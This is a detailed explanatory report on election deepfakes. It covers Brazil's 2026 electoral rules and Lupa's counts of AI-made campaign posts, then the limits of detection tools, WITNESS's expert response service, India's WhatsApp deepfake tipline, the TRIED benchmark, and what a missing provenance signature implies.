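Since 2024, the TSE has banned synthetic audio and video that create, replace or alter a person's image or voice to help or harm a candidate, even if the content is labelled or the person agrees. The federal prosecution service (MPF) guide *Desinformação e uso de IA nas eleições 2026* lists living, dead and fictional people as covered. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose their candidacy or, if elected, their office.

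Lawyers disagreed about whether a deepfake had to look convincing to break the rule. A case from the 2024 race for mayor of Fortaleza largely settled this. A video supporting the candidate Evandro Leitão used manipulated voices to make Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appear to endorse him. Few voters are likely to have believed it. On 8 May 2026 the TSE unanimously rejected Leitão's appeal and held that the ban is "objective", meaning that it applies without proof that the video could mislead anyone (TSE, 2026). The ruling came 19 months after the election.

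There was also a blackout from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. During that time, nobody could publish, repost or pay to promote new AI content that used the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even with a label. Boselli and colleagues presume that the court had Buenos Aires in mind. Hours before the city's 2025 legislative election, an AI-made video falsely showed former president Mauricio Macri announcing that a candidate from his own party had withdrawn.

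They also say the blackout may mostly repeat the deepfake ban, which applies all the time. The blackout seems to add something for still images, though, because the ban mentions only audio and video.

| Example | Under the court's rules |
| --- | --- |
| AI picture of a hospital that a candidate promises to build | Allowed with a label |
| Candidate's own cloned voice, used with consent | Banned |
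| AI video of a celebrity endorsing a candidate | Banned, even with a label |
| Labelled AI still image of a candidate, a month before the vote | Probably allowed if it doesn't spread a falsehood |
| The same image, first posted two days before the vote | Banned |
| AI video that a voter sends to a brother on WhatsApp | Outside the campaign rules |

### What platforms had to do

Platforms share liability if they don't "immediately" remove AI content that breaks the rules during the election period. Boselli and colleagues ask when this obligation begins, which could be when the content is posted, when the platform learns of it, or when there is a complaint or a court order. India's three-hour limit may be too short, but platforms there know when it begins.

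Paid posts make liability more confusing. Under a separate article, a platform is liable for a paid post only if it ignores a court order. The 2026 rules list four exceptions, including false claims about the voting system and political violence against women, but not unlabelled AI content. On one reading, a platform would therefore face stricter liability for an unpaid post with unlabelled AI content than for a paid one. Boselli and colleagues urged the court to state which article prevails.

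The court also required platforms that sell political promotion to add a field where advertisers declare their use of AI. India requires everyone who posts on a large platform to make such a declaration, and the platform must check it. Brazil's field covers only paid posts, and the rules don't specify what the platform should do about a false answer.

The court also barred companies that offer AI tools from letting their systems recommend candidates or make sexual images of them, even when a user asks. It could have used the same article to require these companies to mark their output, but it didn't. Marking would have helped everyone who later had to identify that output.

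### Private messages

The rules exempt messages that individuals send by consent, either privately or in "restricted" groups, but set no size at which a group stops being restricted. A photo in a family chat is clearly exempt, but a WhatsApp group can hold about a thousand people, and a campaign volunteer may run dozens of them. Judges had faced this problem before. *Construindo Consensos*, a review by the Brazilian law school IDP of regional court decisions on deepfakes in 2024, has a section on private groups and messaging channels.

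In July the TSE ordered platforms to write plans for complying with its rules, and its *Portaria nº 463* (2026) lists private messaging among the services these plans can cover. But encryption prevents WhatsApp from checking private chats, groups and communities for missing labels, and WhatsApp's election guide on the TSE's training site notes that users can't turn encryption off.

Boselli and colleagues also point out that the rules don't clearly require platforms to publish their plans, and that a platform that doesn't sell political promotion may not have to write one.

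### What Lupa counted

Lupa's monitoring project, VigIA, began on 16 August, when the official campaign started. Bezerra (2026), in *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições*, reports its results up to 28 September. The team had collected 1,941 suspicious posts and analysed 972 of them. It confirmed the use of AI in 920 and classified 554 of those as deepfakes. Only 371 of the 920, or 40%, included a disclosure that AI had made or altered them.

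The deepfakes often showed journalists reading invented news or celebrities endorsing candidates they hadn't endorsed. Lula appeared in 379 of the 920 posts and Flávio Bolsonaro in 190. About a third of the posts showing Lula attacked his candidacy, while 40% of those showing Bolsonaro promoted his. Jokes and satire made up about a quarter of all the posts.

Campaigns behaved differently from other people. According to Bezerra, official accounts published 24.5% of the posts, which is about 225, and 75 of these had no label. Subtracting the campaigns' posts from the totals gives a comparison:

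| Posts up to 28 September | Official campaign accounts | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-made posts | About 225 | About 695 |
| Without a label | 75 (33%) | 474 (68%) |
| Deepfakes | 29 (13%) | 525 (76%) |

Campaigns labelled about two-thirds of their AI posts, and others labelled about one-third. The gap makes sense because campaigns, unlike anonymous accounts, have lawyers and a candidacy to lose. But part of it may come from how Lupa found the posts. Official accounts are easy to follow, so the team may also have collected their harmless, labelled posts. A post from an unknown account probably had to look suspicious before anyone collected it.

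The comparison also assumes that everyone else had a duty to label. The rule applies to whoever is responsible for campaign material, and a court might not count an ordinary voter's joke about Lula as campaign material.

Campaigns may have got better at labelling AI posts as the weeks passed. Agência Brasil's *Levantamento aponta uso de IA sem identificação por candidatos* (2026) reports that Lupa's first batch, from 16 to 26 August, contained 37 unlabelled AI posts from official accounts. That is about half of the 75 found by the end of September, in about a quarter of the time. Cristina Tardáguila, Lupa's founder, stressed that the posts came from candidates and parties with a legal duty to inform voters, not from anonymous accounts.

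By 24 October, the day before the runoff, the total had reached 1,423 AI-made posts, 54% of them unlabelled, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026). That implies that about 56% of the 503 newly added posts had a label, compared with 40% of the earlier ones. This increase may not mean that labelling improved over time, because Lupa still had 969 collected posts to analyse at the end of September, so many of the newly added posts could have been weeks old. The share of labelled posts by date of posting would help settle this.

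The same problem makes it impossible to judge the blackout. The September figures end three days before the first blackout began, and the October total doesn't count posts published during it separately.

### What the count can't measure

The 1,423 posts are those that Lupa found and confirmed, not a random sample of what Brazilians saw. Of the 972 posts the team had analysed by 28 September, 95% involved AI, which suggests that the team was mostly collecting posts that already looked artificial. Fakes that aroused no suspicion would not have been counted.

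The true number of AI posts was probably much higher. *Fazendas de IA inflam pauta da extrema direita com 255 perfis* (Bortolon, 2026), an investigation for the fact-checking site Aos Fatos, describes a network of 255 profiles that had published more than a thousand AI-made posts. The posts supported the Bolsonaro family or attacked the Supreme Court, and had 58 million views. Lupa had confirmed fewer AI posts than this in the whole country by late September, although the two counts may not cover the same weeks.

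In Lupa's percentages, a joke seen by 200 people counts as much as a fake news report seen by a million. If the unlabelled posts were the popular ones, voters would have seen far fewer labels than the 40% figure suggests, and if campaigns' paid videos drew the most views, voters would have seen more.

Lupa collected the first batch from social networks and messaging apps. Agência Brasil gives the clearest breakdown by platform, with 202 cases on Facebook and 62 on Instagram. If Lupa counted each of the 314 suspicious posts once, at most 50 came from all other networks and messaging apps combined. Brazilians spend a lot of time on WhatsApp, so these counts can't be a fair picture of where fakes travelled, and mostly reflect where researchers can search.

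Definitions of "deepfake" also differ. Bezerra defines it as material that makes a real person appear to say or do something that never happened, and Lupa's 554 include still images. The court's ban covers only audio and video, but it also applies to fictional people and to fakes that wouldn't fool anybody. So not all 554 posts broke the ban, and some of the other 366 AI posts may have.

Older figures have similar limits. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, counted 78 cases in Brazil's 2024 local elections, the first held under the deepfake ban. Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) then reported a 308% increase in a year, or about a fourfold rise, again from Lupa's data. AI fakes surely became more common, but DFRLab and Lupa searched in different ways, so the ratio of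 Lupa's 554 to DFRLab's 78 does not measure growth.

### Labels that people see and marks that software reads

Lupa's 40% refers to disclosure that viewers can see. Nobody seems to have published how many of the posts contained Content Credentials or a hidden watermark such as SynthID. Comparing the two numbers would show where protection failed.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 300 of the roughly 770 unlabelled posts had a SynthID watermark. The platform could have labelled those automatically by reading the watermark, even though the people posting them had not. The other 470 would have come from generators that add no mark, or would have lost it, and only a detector or a human could have caught them. If the split were 700 and 70 instead, Facebook could fix most of Brazil's problem with software. Judging by Indicator's audits, platforms probably left at least some marks unread.

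Lupa could still find out with Google's SynthID Detector, which opened to everyone between the two rounds. Making 1,423 uploads would be slow because bulk checking is banned, but a random sample of 200 would be enough to estimate the share within about seven percentage points. Lupa would learn less by checking for Content Credentials, because it would need the original files, which only the people who posted them have.

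### How often detection tools failed

Lupa and FAAP, a university in São Paulo, also found at least 40 AI-made political videos and images that went viral between February and June 2026, before the campaign. The OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that detection tools "frequently failed" to identify them. It gives no failure rate, so the finding is hard to use.

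With so few items, even an exactly reported rate would be a rough estimate. If a tool missed 10 of 40, its true failure rate on similar posts could plausibly be between 14% and 40%. Still, viral posts are a sensible test, because they are the posts people most need to check and they have usually been compressed several times.

The finding also affects how far to trust Lupa's later count. VigIA, working with Recod.ai, an AI laboratory at the University of Campinas, used three detection tools, and researchers then reviewed the results. This is more careful than relying on one score from a website, but the 920 would not include a fake that all three tools and the reviewers missed.

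Pesquisa FAPESP (2026), the magazine of São Paulo's research funding agency, describes how the laboratory's tools examined one false video. One tool flagged unnatural facial movements, a distorted background and a watch that changed model. Another found distortions in a flag and problems at the edges of the picture. Human review matters here because a reviewer can look at the watch and decide whether the tool is right, which isn't possible with a bare probability.

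Real footage also raised doubts. In August a video of Lula supporting politicians in Ceará spread because his left hand seemed to have five fingers, although he lost one in a factory accident as a young man. Projeto Comprova's *Vídeo de Lula com dez dedos gera discussão sobre uso de IA* (2026), from a coalition of Brazilian newsrooms, describes how people suspected AI and some claimed that the man was a body double. A signed record of how the campaign had filmed and edited the video would have been the quickest way to answer these doubts.

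### What the courts did

The court's written rules are strict, but judges were sometimes reluctant to intervene. In August the TSE (2026) considered a request for urgent action against an unlabelled attack video that appeared to use AI. It started from the principle that electoral courts should interfere as little as possible in public debate and should protect political criticism even when it is harsh, ironic or unpleasant. That principle is reasonable, but it means that an unlabelled video won't always be removed at once.

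At its national convention on 25 July, Flávio Bolsonaro's Liberal Party (PL) showed an AI version of Jair Bolsonaro, who was under house arrest. Correio Braziliense (2026) presented this as a use of deepfakes despite the ban, though the party had some room to argue because the campaign hadn't officially begun. The monitoring group Observatório IA nas Eleições found that Flávio Bolsonaro and the PL led the political use of deepfakes in the pre-campaign period (Motta, 2026, *Flávio e PL lideram uso político de deepfakes na pré-campanha, revela levantamento*).

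The rule on evidence may be the most important one for people with genuine footage. When a complaint concerns AI content and the person complaining would find it too hard to prove the manipulation, a judge may shift the burden of proof to the person who posted the content, who then has to show how and at which stages AI was used, and that the information is true.

Suppose a woman photographs a candidate's aide handing out cash near a polling station and posts the picture publicly. The candidate complains that it is an unlabelled AI image. If the judge shifts the burden of proof, the woman has to prove that she didn't use AI, but an ordinary photo contains no record showing that. Boselli and colleagues warn that campaigns could use the rule in this way against authentic material, and note that someone who only reposted a file may not know how it was made. They also consider automatic detectors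 too unreliable to serve as proof by themselves.

Capture signing would help here more than almost anywhere else. If she had taken the photo on a Pixel 10 and kept the original, she could give the judge a signed record from the moment of capture. With a cheap phone, she would have only the file, its editable metadata and any witnesses willing to come forward, so the same rule would be harder to meet. A judge must give reasons for shifting the burden of proof, so a careful one could refuse to shift it in a case like this.

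### Who got help

Candidates had the most help. Platforms had to give them and their parties a special channel for reporting illegal content, and YouTube opened its likeness-detection tool to candidates. Those who register with an identity document and a short video of their face can see uploads that seem to show an AI version of them and ask YouTube to remove them. The tool looks for faces, so it is much less useful against a cloned voice over a slideshow. It also works only on YouTube, while Lupa's first batch came mostly from Facebook and Instagram.

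Meta told the electoral courts in a training presentation that it uses AI to find posts that break its rules and remove them before anyone reports them, but this doesn't help in private WhatsApp chats.

Institutions could also call on experts. The new rules let electoral courts sign agreements with universities whose staff can examine digital evidence. The Campinas laboratory had already lent its deepfake detector to the police forces of both houses of Congress.

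The journalists and celebrities whose faces appeared in so many of the fakes were entitled to the special reporting channel only if they were candidates. Otherwise they could use the ordinary report button or go to court, though even a court may not be able to do much about an anonymous account. Beatriz Farrugia, who led Lupa's report, said the dominance of ordinary users made enforcement difficult because it is so hard to find out who runs these accounts. The 2026 rules let judges remove fake or automated profiles, but only if they repeatedly commit electoral crimes or repeat falsehoods that the courts have already identified.

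The court required platforms to explain a removal and allow an appeal, but only for paid posts in the four exceptional categories. Boselli and colleagues welcome this duty as a first in Brazilian election law. If a platform mistakenly removed a woman's genuine, unpaid photo of vote-buying as suspected AI, she would depend on the platform's own appeals process, with perhaps a few days left before the vote.

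Voters who received a fake in a WhatsApp group had the least help. The labelling rules didn't cover the message, WhatsApp couldn't check it, and Lupa probably never counted it. If the sender had cropped off the label, a voter's best chance of identifying the fake was to forward it to a fact-checker, who might not answer before Sunday's vote.

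## Expert help for fact-checkers without forensic tools

A video that a Brazilian voter forwards to a fact-checker over WhatsApp will almost certainly arrive without a usable signature or watermark. Unless SynthID settles the case, the fact-checker has only the pixels and the sound to examine.

A fact-checker in Dhaka might receive a voice message in which a candidate seems to withdraw from an election. Software can look for traces of voice cloning, but it makes mistakes, so she also needs someone who knows when to distrust it. She needs genuine recordings of the candidate so that an expert can compare the voices, and she needs the answer before people vote. A large broadcaster can buy most of this, but a newsroom of three people usually can't.

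Sam Gregory, who runs WITNESS, describes a "detection equity gap". In Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023), he said that detection tools are "not available to the people who need it the most", and that many journalists and fact-checkers also lack the skills to use them.

### The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

WITNESS set up the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 to narrow that gap. Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups can send it a suspicious file, which WITNESS passes to specialists at universities and detection companies. They run their own tools, many of which outsiders can't use, and judge the results. WITNESS then turns their findings into plain language for the person who asked, including the reasons for any doubt. More than 40 experts give their time and software for free, according to anlen and Wojciak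 (2025), in *TRIED*. (The first author, shirin anlen, spells the name in lower case.)

The service isn't open to the general public and doesn't take every case. WITNESS's *Expression of interest*, a form for people who want to join, describes the Force as handling some of the most difficult cases and makes any expansion depend on resources. In it, WITNESS promises a "timely" assessment, but it doesn't appear to have published a typical turnaround time.

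WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* reports that partners in Africa sent 30% of the cases in the first two years, those in Asia and Europe 28% each, and those in Latin America 14%. Nearly two-thirds of the cases were audio recordings, 31% were videos and 5% were images. The large share of audio is consistent with the Force's pilot, in which fake audio seemed the easiest kind to make and the hardest to detect, anlen told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

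In 36% of the cases, the tools gave no reliable result. WITNESS mainly blames poor-quality files, especially heavily compressed ones, and tools whose training data didn't represent the files they had to analyse.

That percentage comes from a small number of cases. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* mentions more than 40, but the published percentages closely fit a set of 36, with 13 failures, 11 cases from Africa and five from Latin America. If the tools failed in 13 of 36 cases, the true failure rate on similar cases could plausibly be between 22% and 52%, and five cases are too few to estimate a rate for Latin America.

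The figure probably overstates how often detection fails on ordinary files, because the Force chooses hard ones. It also measures only the tools, not the whole investigation. In a third of the cases the experts turned to other methods, such as examining metadata or tracking the accounts that had posted the file, and this sometimes settled a question that the tools couldn't. But the experts had some of the best tools available and understood them, so a local newsroom using a free website would probably do worse on the same files.

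### Two recordings of a minister

In April 2023 K. Annamalai, who led India's ruling party, the BJP, in the southern state of Tamil Nadu, released a recording said to be of the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan. In the noisy 26-second clip, a man accuses members of Thiagarajan's party, the DMK, of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Thiagarajan called the clip fabricated. According to South First, he published a statement with two technical analyses that found it inauthentic. The News Minute (2023) reported that Annamalai dismissed the analyses as the work of the DMK's own IT staff and asked what was stopping the minister from seeking an independent forensic analysis.

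Three days later Annamalai released a second clip, 56 seconds long and much clearer, in which the speaker criticises the DMK and praises the BJP. Thiagarajan denied that one too. Rest of World sent both clips to the Force, which arranged three separate examinations.

| Team | First clip, 26 seconds | Second clip, 56 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMedia, a detection company | Inconclusive because of the noise | Authentic, with 87% confidence |
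| University of Naples Federico II | Matched his voice at first, then less well, perhaps because of the noise | Authentic throughout |
| Reality Defender, a detection company | "Very likely fake" | Likely authentic |

The teams reached their verdicts in different ways. DeepMedia had people listen to the clips before running its detector. The Naples researchers collected 50 minutes of clean audio from three of Thiagarajan's speeches on YouTube and measured how much the voice in each clip differed from his. Reality Defender noticed that several words in the first clip were lost, as if voice-conversion software had failed to pronounce them. A bad microphone or heavy compression can also cut out words, so the missing words are weaker evidence than they may seem. In the second clip, the company pointed to broken sentences, filler words and changes of emotion that were hard to imitate with fake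 speech generators.

Three teams reached the same conclusion by different methods, which makes a strong case that the second clip was real. DeepMedia argued that no text-to-speech system of the time could easily produce English in a southern Indian accent at that quality. That argument is weaker now because voice cloning has improved a great deal, so an expert who heard the same clip today would have to rely more on the comparison with real speeches.

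No one established whether the first clip was genuine. In August 2023 the Supreme Court dismissed a voter's petition for an inquiry into the recordings and refused to send them to the Central Forensic Science Laboratory. LiveLaw's *'Bogus Petition'* (2023) reports that the chief justice said the audio had no evidentiary value and called it hearsay at best. Thiagarajan was no longer finance minister by then. The petitioner argued that the clips were the reason, but the judges declined to look into a political decision.

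The public therefore got an independent answer about one clip, more than a month after its release, although part of that time went into reporting the story. That answer was limited, because a finding that a voice is real doesn't show that nobody cut the recording to change its meaning, or that the speaker's claims about his party were true.

During India's 2024 election, the Force had an easier time with a supposed phone call between the politician Swati Maliwal and the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee. The overlapping voices made analysis harder, but the fact-checking outlet Logically Facts got a result from a detection tool and then a second from WITNESS, which used DeepMedia's detectors. Both results suggested that AI was used.

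### A denied speech in Ghana and a photo in Mexico

During Ghana's 2024 election, a vice-presidential candidate made controversial promises in a speech, then dismissed the video as fake when it spread. The Force's experts concluded that it was authentic but found it hard to produce evidence for this. A detector can point to traces of AI, but if it finds none, the video may be real or the detector may have missed something.

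The setting of the video did more than the software to show that it was real. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) lists several camera angles, a large crowd and a sign language interpreter, which were almost impossible to fake together at the time. Video generators have since become much better at long, coherent scenes, so this argument is weaker now. Recordings that different people in the crowd made on their own phones would still be strong evidence.

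The results in Sudan were mixed. In May 2023, amid rumours that the paramilitary leader Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo was dead, an account in his name posted an audio message. An analysis arranged by WITNESS found it very likely authentic. But the Force couldn't reach a conclusion about a walkie-talkie recording in which military leaders seemed to order attacks on civilians, because radio changes the frequencies in a voice and the detectors were trained on ordinary recordings. The experts were right to report low confidence instead of guessing, but this left the fact-checkers without an answer on an alleged war crime.

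In Mexico, journalists examined a viral image of President Andrés Manuel López Obrador with the drug trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán. They had two versions, apparently an original photo and a manipulated copy, and ran both through several public detectors. The results conflicted, and one detector flagged the original as manipulated. The Force's experts, who had better tools, concluded with high confidence that the viral image was manipulated. A journalist who used only one public detector could have published the wrong conclusion.

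### Voices that nobody has on file

The Naples team's method, called person-of-interest detection, suits these cases well. Software turns short stretches of a person's genuine speech into lists of numbers that capture how they talk, does the same with the disputed clip, and measures the distance between them. A distance below a set threshold counts as a match. The method works even when nobody knows which cloning tool a forger used, and it can also expose a human impersonator, whom a detector looking for traces of AI would pass as real.

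It does need enough recordings of the person's genuine speech. Thiagarajan had given a talk at the Oxford Union, but a local journalist in Venezuela, whose case also reached the Force, had too little public audio for the tools to use. The woman who photographed the collapsed bridge would have the same problem if someone cloned her voice to fake a confession that she had staged the picture.

*Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes the detailed analysis experts can do when they have voice samples. A leaked recording seemed to show the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure discussing his influence over the country's media. One team made an AI clone of Claure's voice and compared it with the recording to see whether the leak sounded like a fake. For a supposed recording of Bolivia's former president Evo Morales, a native Spanish-speaking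 linguist studied the rhythm and grammar and helped confirm that it was authentic.

Few fact-checkers can consult a linguist, and even the Force often lacks one for the language in question. Its experts reported several times that they didn't know the local language and had to rely on their tools alone, so they couldn't tell when a result was false.

### How compression removes the evidence

Most image and video detectors look for faint patterns that a generator leaves behind, such as textures that are slightly too regular. Compression saves space by throwing away this kind of fine detail. JPEG, for example, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from coarse to fine. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed number, which is larger for finer patterns, and rounds the result.

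Suppose a generator has left a fine pattern with a strength of 6, where a real photo would have 0. If the app divides by 40 and rounds, the generated picture's 0.15 becomes 0, the same as the real photo's value. This erases the difference the detector relied on. Even a better detector can't recover it from that file, although it may find other evidence. Audio compression similarly drops sounds that listeners would barely notice.

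Each repost degrades a file further, and apps add their own patterns, which can confuse a detector trained on clean files. Experts sometimes receive a recording of a recording. The Force received a clip of an Israeli strike on Tehran that someone had filmed from a monitor playing security footage, and an alleged WhatsApp conversation involving Morales that someone had played on one device and recorded on another. In tests of public detectors, cropping an AI image or lowering its resolution could change a correct "fake" result to "authentic".

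### What tests show about languages and faces

The broadest test so far is Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of real and fake media that circulated online in 2024. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. The test scores detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real file. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Leading open-source detectors scored 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than they had on older test sets. A 50% drop would take a score of 0.96 to 0.48, which is no better than guessing.

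Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts. Open-source detectors improved a lot after further training on the new collection, as anlen and Wojciak point out. That is encouraging because it suggests that much of the weakness comes from the training data, which people can change. But the fakes are from 2024 and today's generators are better, so an older detector without further training may do worse on newer fakes.

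Evidence about particular languages and faces comes mostly from the Force's cases. Some tools couldn't analyse an audio clip attributed to a former Cambodian prime minister because they didn't support Khmer. Experts also had trouble with Libyan Arabic and Bolivian Spanish. Spanish is among the best-covered languages in the field, but a detector trained on speech from Madrid and Mexico City may still perform poorly on speech from La Paz.

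The experts who examined a video of a Ghanaian politician thought that compression and the politician's darker skin could together mislead their tools. Popular detectors rely on datasets made up largely of white faces, and some are more likely to label real footage as fake when it shows people who aren't white. This error harms a witness more than mistaking a fake for real footage would.

Cases like these can show that a problem exists, but not how large it is. The Ghanaian video was compressed and showed a dark-skinned man, so nobody can separate the effects of compression and skin tone. A controlled test would film people with different skin tones in the same light, make fakes of each with the same tool, and send every file through WhatsApp before running the detectors. An audio version would clone speakers of Hausa, Bengali and English from samples of equal length. Results broken down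 by skin tone and language would be far more useful to a newsroom in Kano than an average over 52 languages.

Many video detectors also analyze only faces, so they are useless for generated videos of explosions, fires, collapsing bridges and other scenes without people in close-up.

Tools can also flag ordinary editing. In Georgia, a tool flagged a video submitted as evidence against protesters because it contained blurred sections and a red circle. The experts explained that these were routine annotations. A human rights group that blurs bystanders' faces before publishing could have its video flagged for the same reason, with no expert on hand to explain the edits.

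### India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit

Unlike the Force, India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit takes requests from the public, who can forward suspicious recordings or videos to its WhatsApp number. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of Indian fact-checkers and other organisations, set it up with support from Meta. Meta's *MCA’s WhatsApp Helpline* (2024) announced the plan in February 2024, and the service opened in March, less than a month before voting began in India's general election.

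Pamposh Raina, who heads the unit, describes how it works in *Year of elections* (Raina, 2024). A chatbot asks the user for the file and offers short videos in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu about recognising fakes. Staff review each file. If they suspect AI, they run several detection tools, and if at least three indicate manipulation, they send the file to outside forensic experts. The unit then publishes a report on its website and sends it to the person who asked. Twelve media organisations share their fact-checks with the unit and help with translation and regional context.

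Requiring three tools to agree prevents a lot of false accusations, but it probably lets some fakes through. Suppose, with invented figures, that the unit runs five tools, each of which wrongly flags 5% of real recordings and catches 60% of fakes. If their mistakes were independent, three or more tools would wrongly flag only about one real recording in 900, but they would catch only 68% of fakes, so nearly a third would never reach the experts. In practice the mistakes aren't independent, because the same background music can fool all five tools. *What is the DAU* (2026), by Tattle, an Indian organisation that built the unit's software, confirms that the tools can contradict each other.

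The rule also favours likely fakes. A real recording that a politician calls a deepfake should set off few alarms, so it wouldn't reach the experts by this route, even though fact-checkers need them most in such cases. The unit can report that a file is authentic or that it is synthetic, so its staff may handle these recordings differently.

By August 2024 the unit had reviewed hundreds of audio and video files. Raina saw fewer full deepfakes than expected, and more crude edits with an AI voice on top or real videos with a synthetic voice track. The tipline doesn't cover still images, so the man in Bihar who received a picture of a collapsed bridge would have to send it to an ordinary fact-checker.

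The unit can report fakes to the company whose tool made them, which no provenance label does. After its experts traced fake voices to the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs and the unit reported them, the company banned a series of users.

The unit still appears to be running. In March 2026 Tattle wrote about the unit's work in the present tense and said it had organised the unit's data for public release. Neither Tattle nor the unit seems to have published a turnaround time, but an outsider might be able to calculate one from the released data if it includes dates.

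Funding is the obvious weak point. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit's *Who are we?* page lists Meta as its supporter, and Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025. Meta has a good reason to fund the unit, because it owns WhatsApp, whose compression makes the unit's work harder, but it has no obligation to continue.

### Looking for an African equivalent

No African organisation appears to run a comparable tipline for suspected AI media. Fact-checkers such as Africa Check accept tips over WhatsApp, but they mainly check claims and usually have to send forensic questions about a voice elsewhere. For Ghana's 2024 election, WITNESS connected local journalists to the Force. Brazil, by contrast, has the laboratory at Campinas that helped Lupa check election posts.

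An African service would need to cover more languages than India's. Four languages reach a large share of Indians but wouldn't cover Nigeria and Kenya, let alone the whole continent. The service would also need to handle crude fakes. CIVICUS (2025), an international alliance of civil society groups, found that "cheapfakes", made with simple editing software, had cast doubt on the fitness for office of Namibia's president, Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah. A tool that searches for traces of AI would miss many of these. A shared forensic team with fact-checkers in several countries would probably be more useful than a separate detector for each country.

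### The TRIED benchmark

WITNESS used lessons from its casework to develop TRIED (Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection), which it officially launched in July 2025. TRIED has six pillars for judging whether a detector is useful to the people who need it.

| Pillar | What it asks of a detector | An example from the casework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance in real-world conditions | Does it work on noisy, compressed files? | A leaked Nigerian conversation with background music, which experts couldn't settle |
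| Transparency and explainability | Does it explain its result and its limits? | Fact-checkers who couldn't interpret confidence scores |
| Targeted accessibility | Can the intended users afford and operate it? | A voice tool that required Python programming |
| Fairness and representation | Did its makers train and test it on the people and languages it will meet? | The video of a Ghanaian politician |
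| Durability and resilience | Do its makers update it, and withdraw it when it is out of date? | Teams that retrained their tools on noisy audio after cases from Sudan, India and Nigeria |
| Integration with other verification | Does it fit into a wider investigation? | A photo of a Ukrainian soldier that experts settled by hand after the tools disagreed |

The benchmark includes a checklist, worth up to 177 points, that a tool's developers fill in themselves. They report, for instance, whether they trained the tool on low-resolution files and telephone audio, whether it can work offline, and whether it avoids labelling everything as simply "real" or "fake". Each "yes" earns three points, a "to do" with a reason earns two, and a "no" with a reason earns one.

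This scoring gives generous credit for plans. A developer who had done nothing on the list but could justify a plan for every item would get two-thirds of the points. The checklist also includes no test files, so newsrooms can't use it to compare detectors' accuracy. It would work better as a list of questions for a newsroom to ask before buying a tool.

Neither WITNESS nor any detector's developer appears to have published a score. According to WITNESS's *Our Work on AI*, the organisation asked NIST, the American standards agency, in May 2025 to include the benchmark in its AI standards. Scores will probably become common only if a regulator or a large buyer demands them.

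### Asking for help compared with reading a mark

Where provenance works, checking a file is much faster and takes less effort than asking for forensic help, because the preparation happens before anyone doubts the file. Forensic experts can examine files that nobody prepared, but every request takes up somebody's time.

| | Provenance mark | Rapid Response Force | Deepfakes Analysis Unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
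| Time to an answer | Seconds, if the mark survives | Not published | Not published |
| Who pays | Phone makers, AI companies | WITNESS, and experts who work for free | Meta and partner organisations |
| Who can ask | Anyone with the right checker | Journalists, fact-checkers, human rights groups | Anyone with WhatsApp |
| Files covered | Only marked ones | Audio, video and images | Audio and video |
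| Known volume | No practical limit | About 40 cases in two years | Hundreds of files in five months |

Volume is the hardest limit to overcome. If each case needed three teams for four hours each, the 1,423 AI-made posts that Lupa confirmed during Brazil's campaign would have taken about 17,000 hours. Shared equally among the Force's 40 volunteers, that would have been a full-time job for each of them for all ten weeks of the campaign. Experts therefore have to choose, and they sensibly choose recordings that could change an election or start violence, so a minister's leaked phone call will usually get their attention before a shopkeeper's cloned voice.

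The two approaches could complement each other. If the organisers of the Ghanaian rally had kept a signed original of the speech, a journalist could have answered the candidate's denial in minutes. The Force would have had one fewer difficult case, leaving its experts more time for files that could not have carried a mark, such as a wartime radio intercept.

Until then, fact-checkers can look for a better copy before asking for help. The fact-checker in Dhaka could ask whoever forwarded the voice message where it came from and work back towards the first person who had it. If that person still has the original recording, they can send it as a document, which WhatsApp doesn't compress. Even without a signature, an early copy gives an expert far more to examine than a recording of a recording.

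## What people conclude when a photo carries no mark

Most people who receive a doubtful photo will decide whether to believe it by looking at it, without tracing it back to an early copy or sending it to an expert. As Content Credentials spread, some people may treat a missing credential as a reason for doubt. A witness whose phone can't sign photos could then be less likely to be believed than if nobody's phone signed them.

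WITNESS's *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025) warns that readers might trust one journalist's picture over another's because only one of them had the right tools, and that courts might dismiss evidence of abuses because it lacked signed metadata. Both scenarios are hypothetical. Young and colleagues at Microsoft also think viewers may grow more sceptical of unsigned media as they see more signed media.

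### How much a missing signature should count

In an invented example, suppose half of all doubtful photos are fake and no fake carries a camera signature. In a place where 80% of real photos arrive signed, 1,000 doubtful photos would include 500 fakes and 100 unsigned real photos, so an unsigned photo has a 17% chance of being real. Where only 5% of real photos arrive signed, there would be 475 unsigned real photos, and the chance is 49%.

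More generally, if *r* is the share of doubtful photos that are real, and *s* is the share of real photos that arrive signed, then

P(real | unsigned) = *r*(1 − *s*) / (*r*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *r*).

If a share *s* of real photos are signed and fakes never are, a missing signature multiplies the odds that a photo is real by 1 − *s*. Where 80% of real photos are signed, this cuts the odds to a fifth of their previous value, but where only 5% are signed, it cuts them by just a twentieth.

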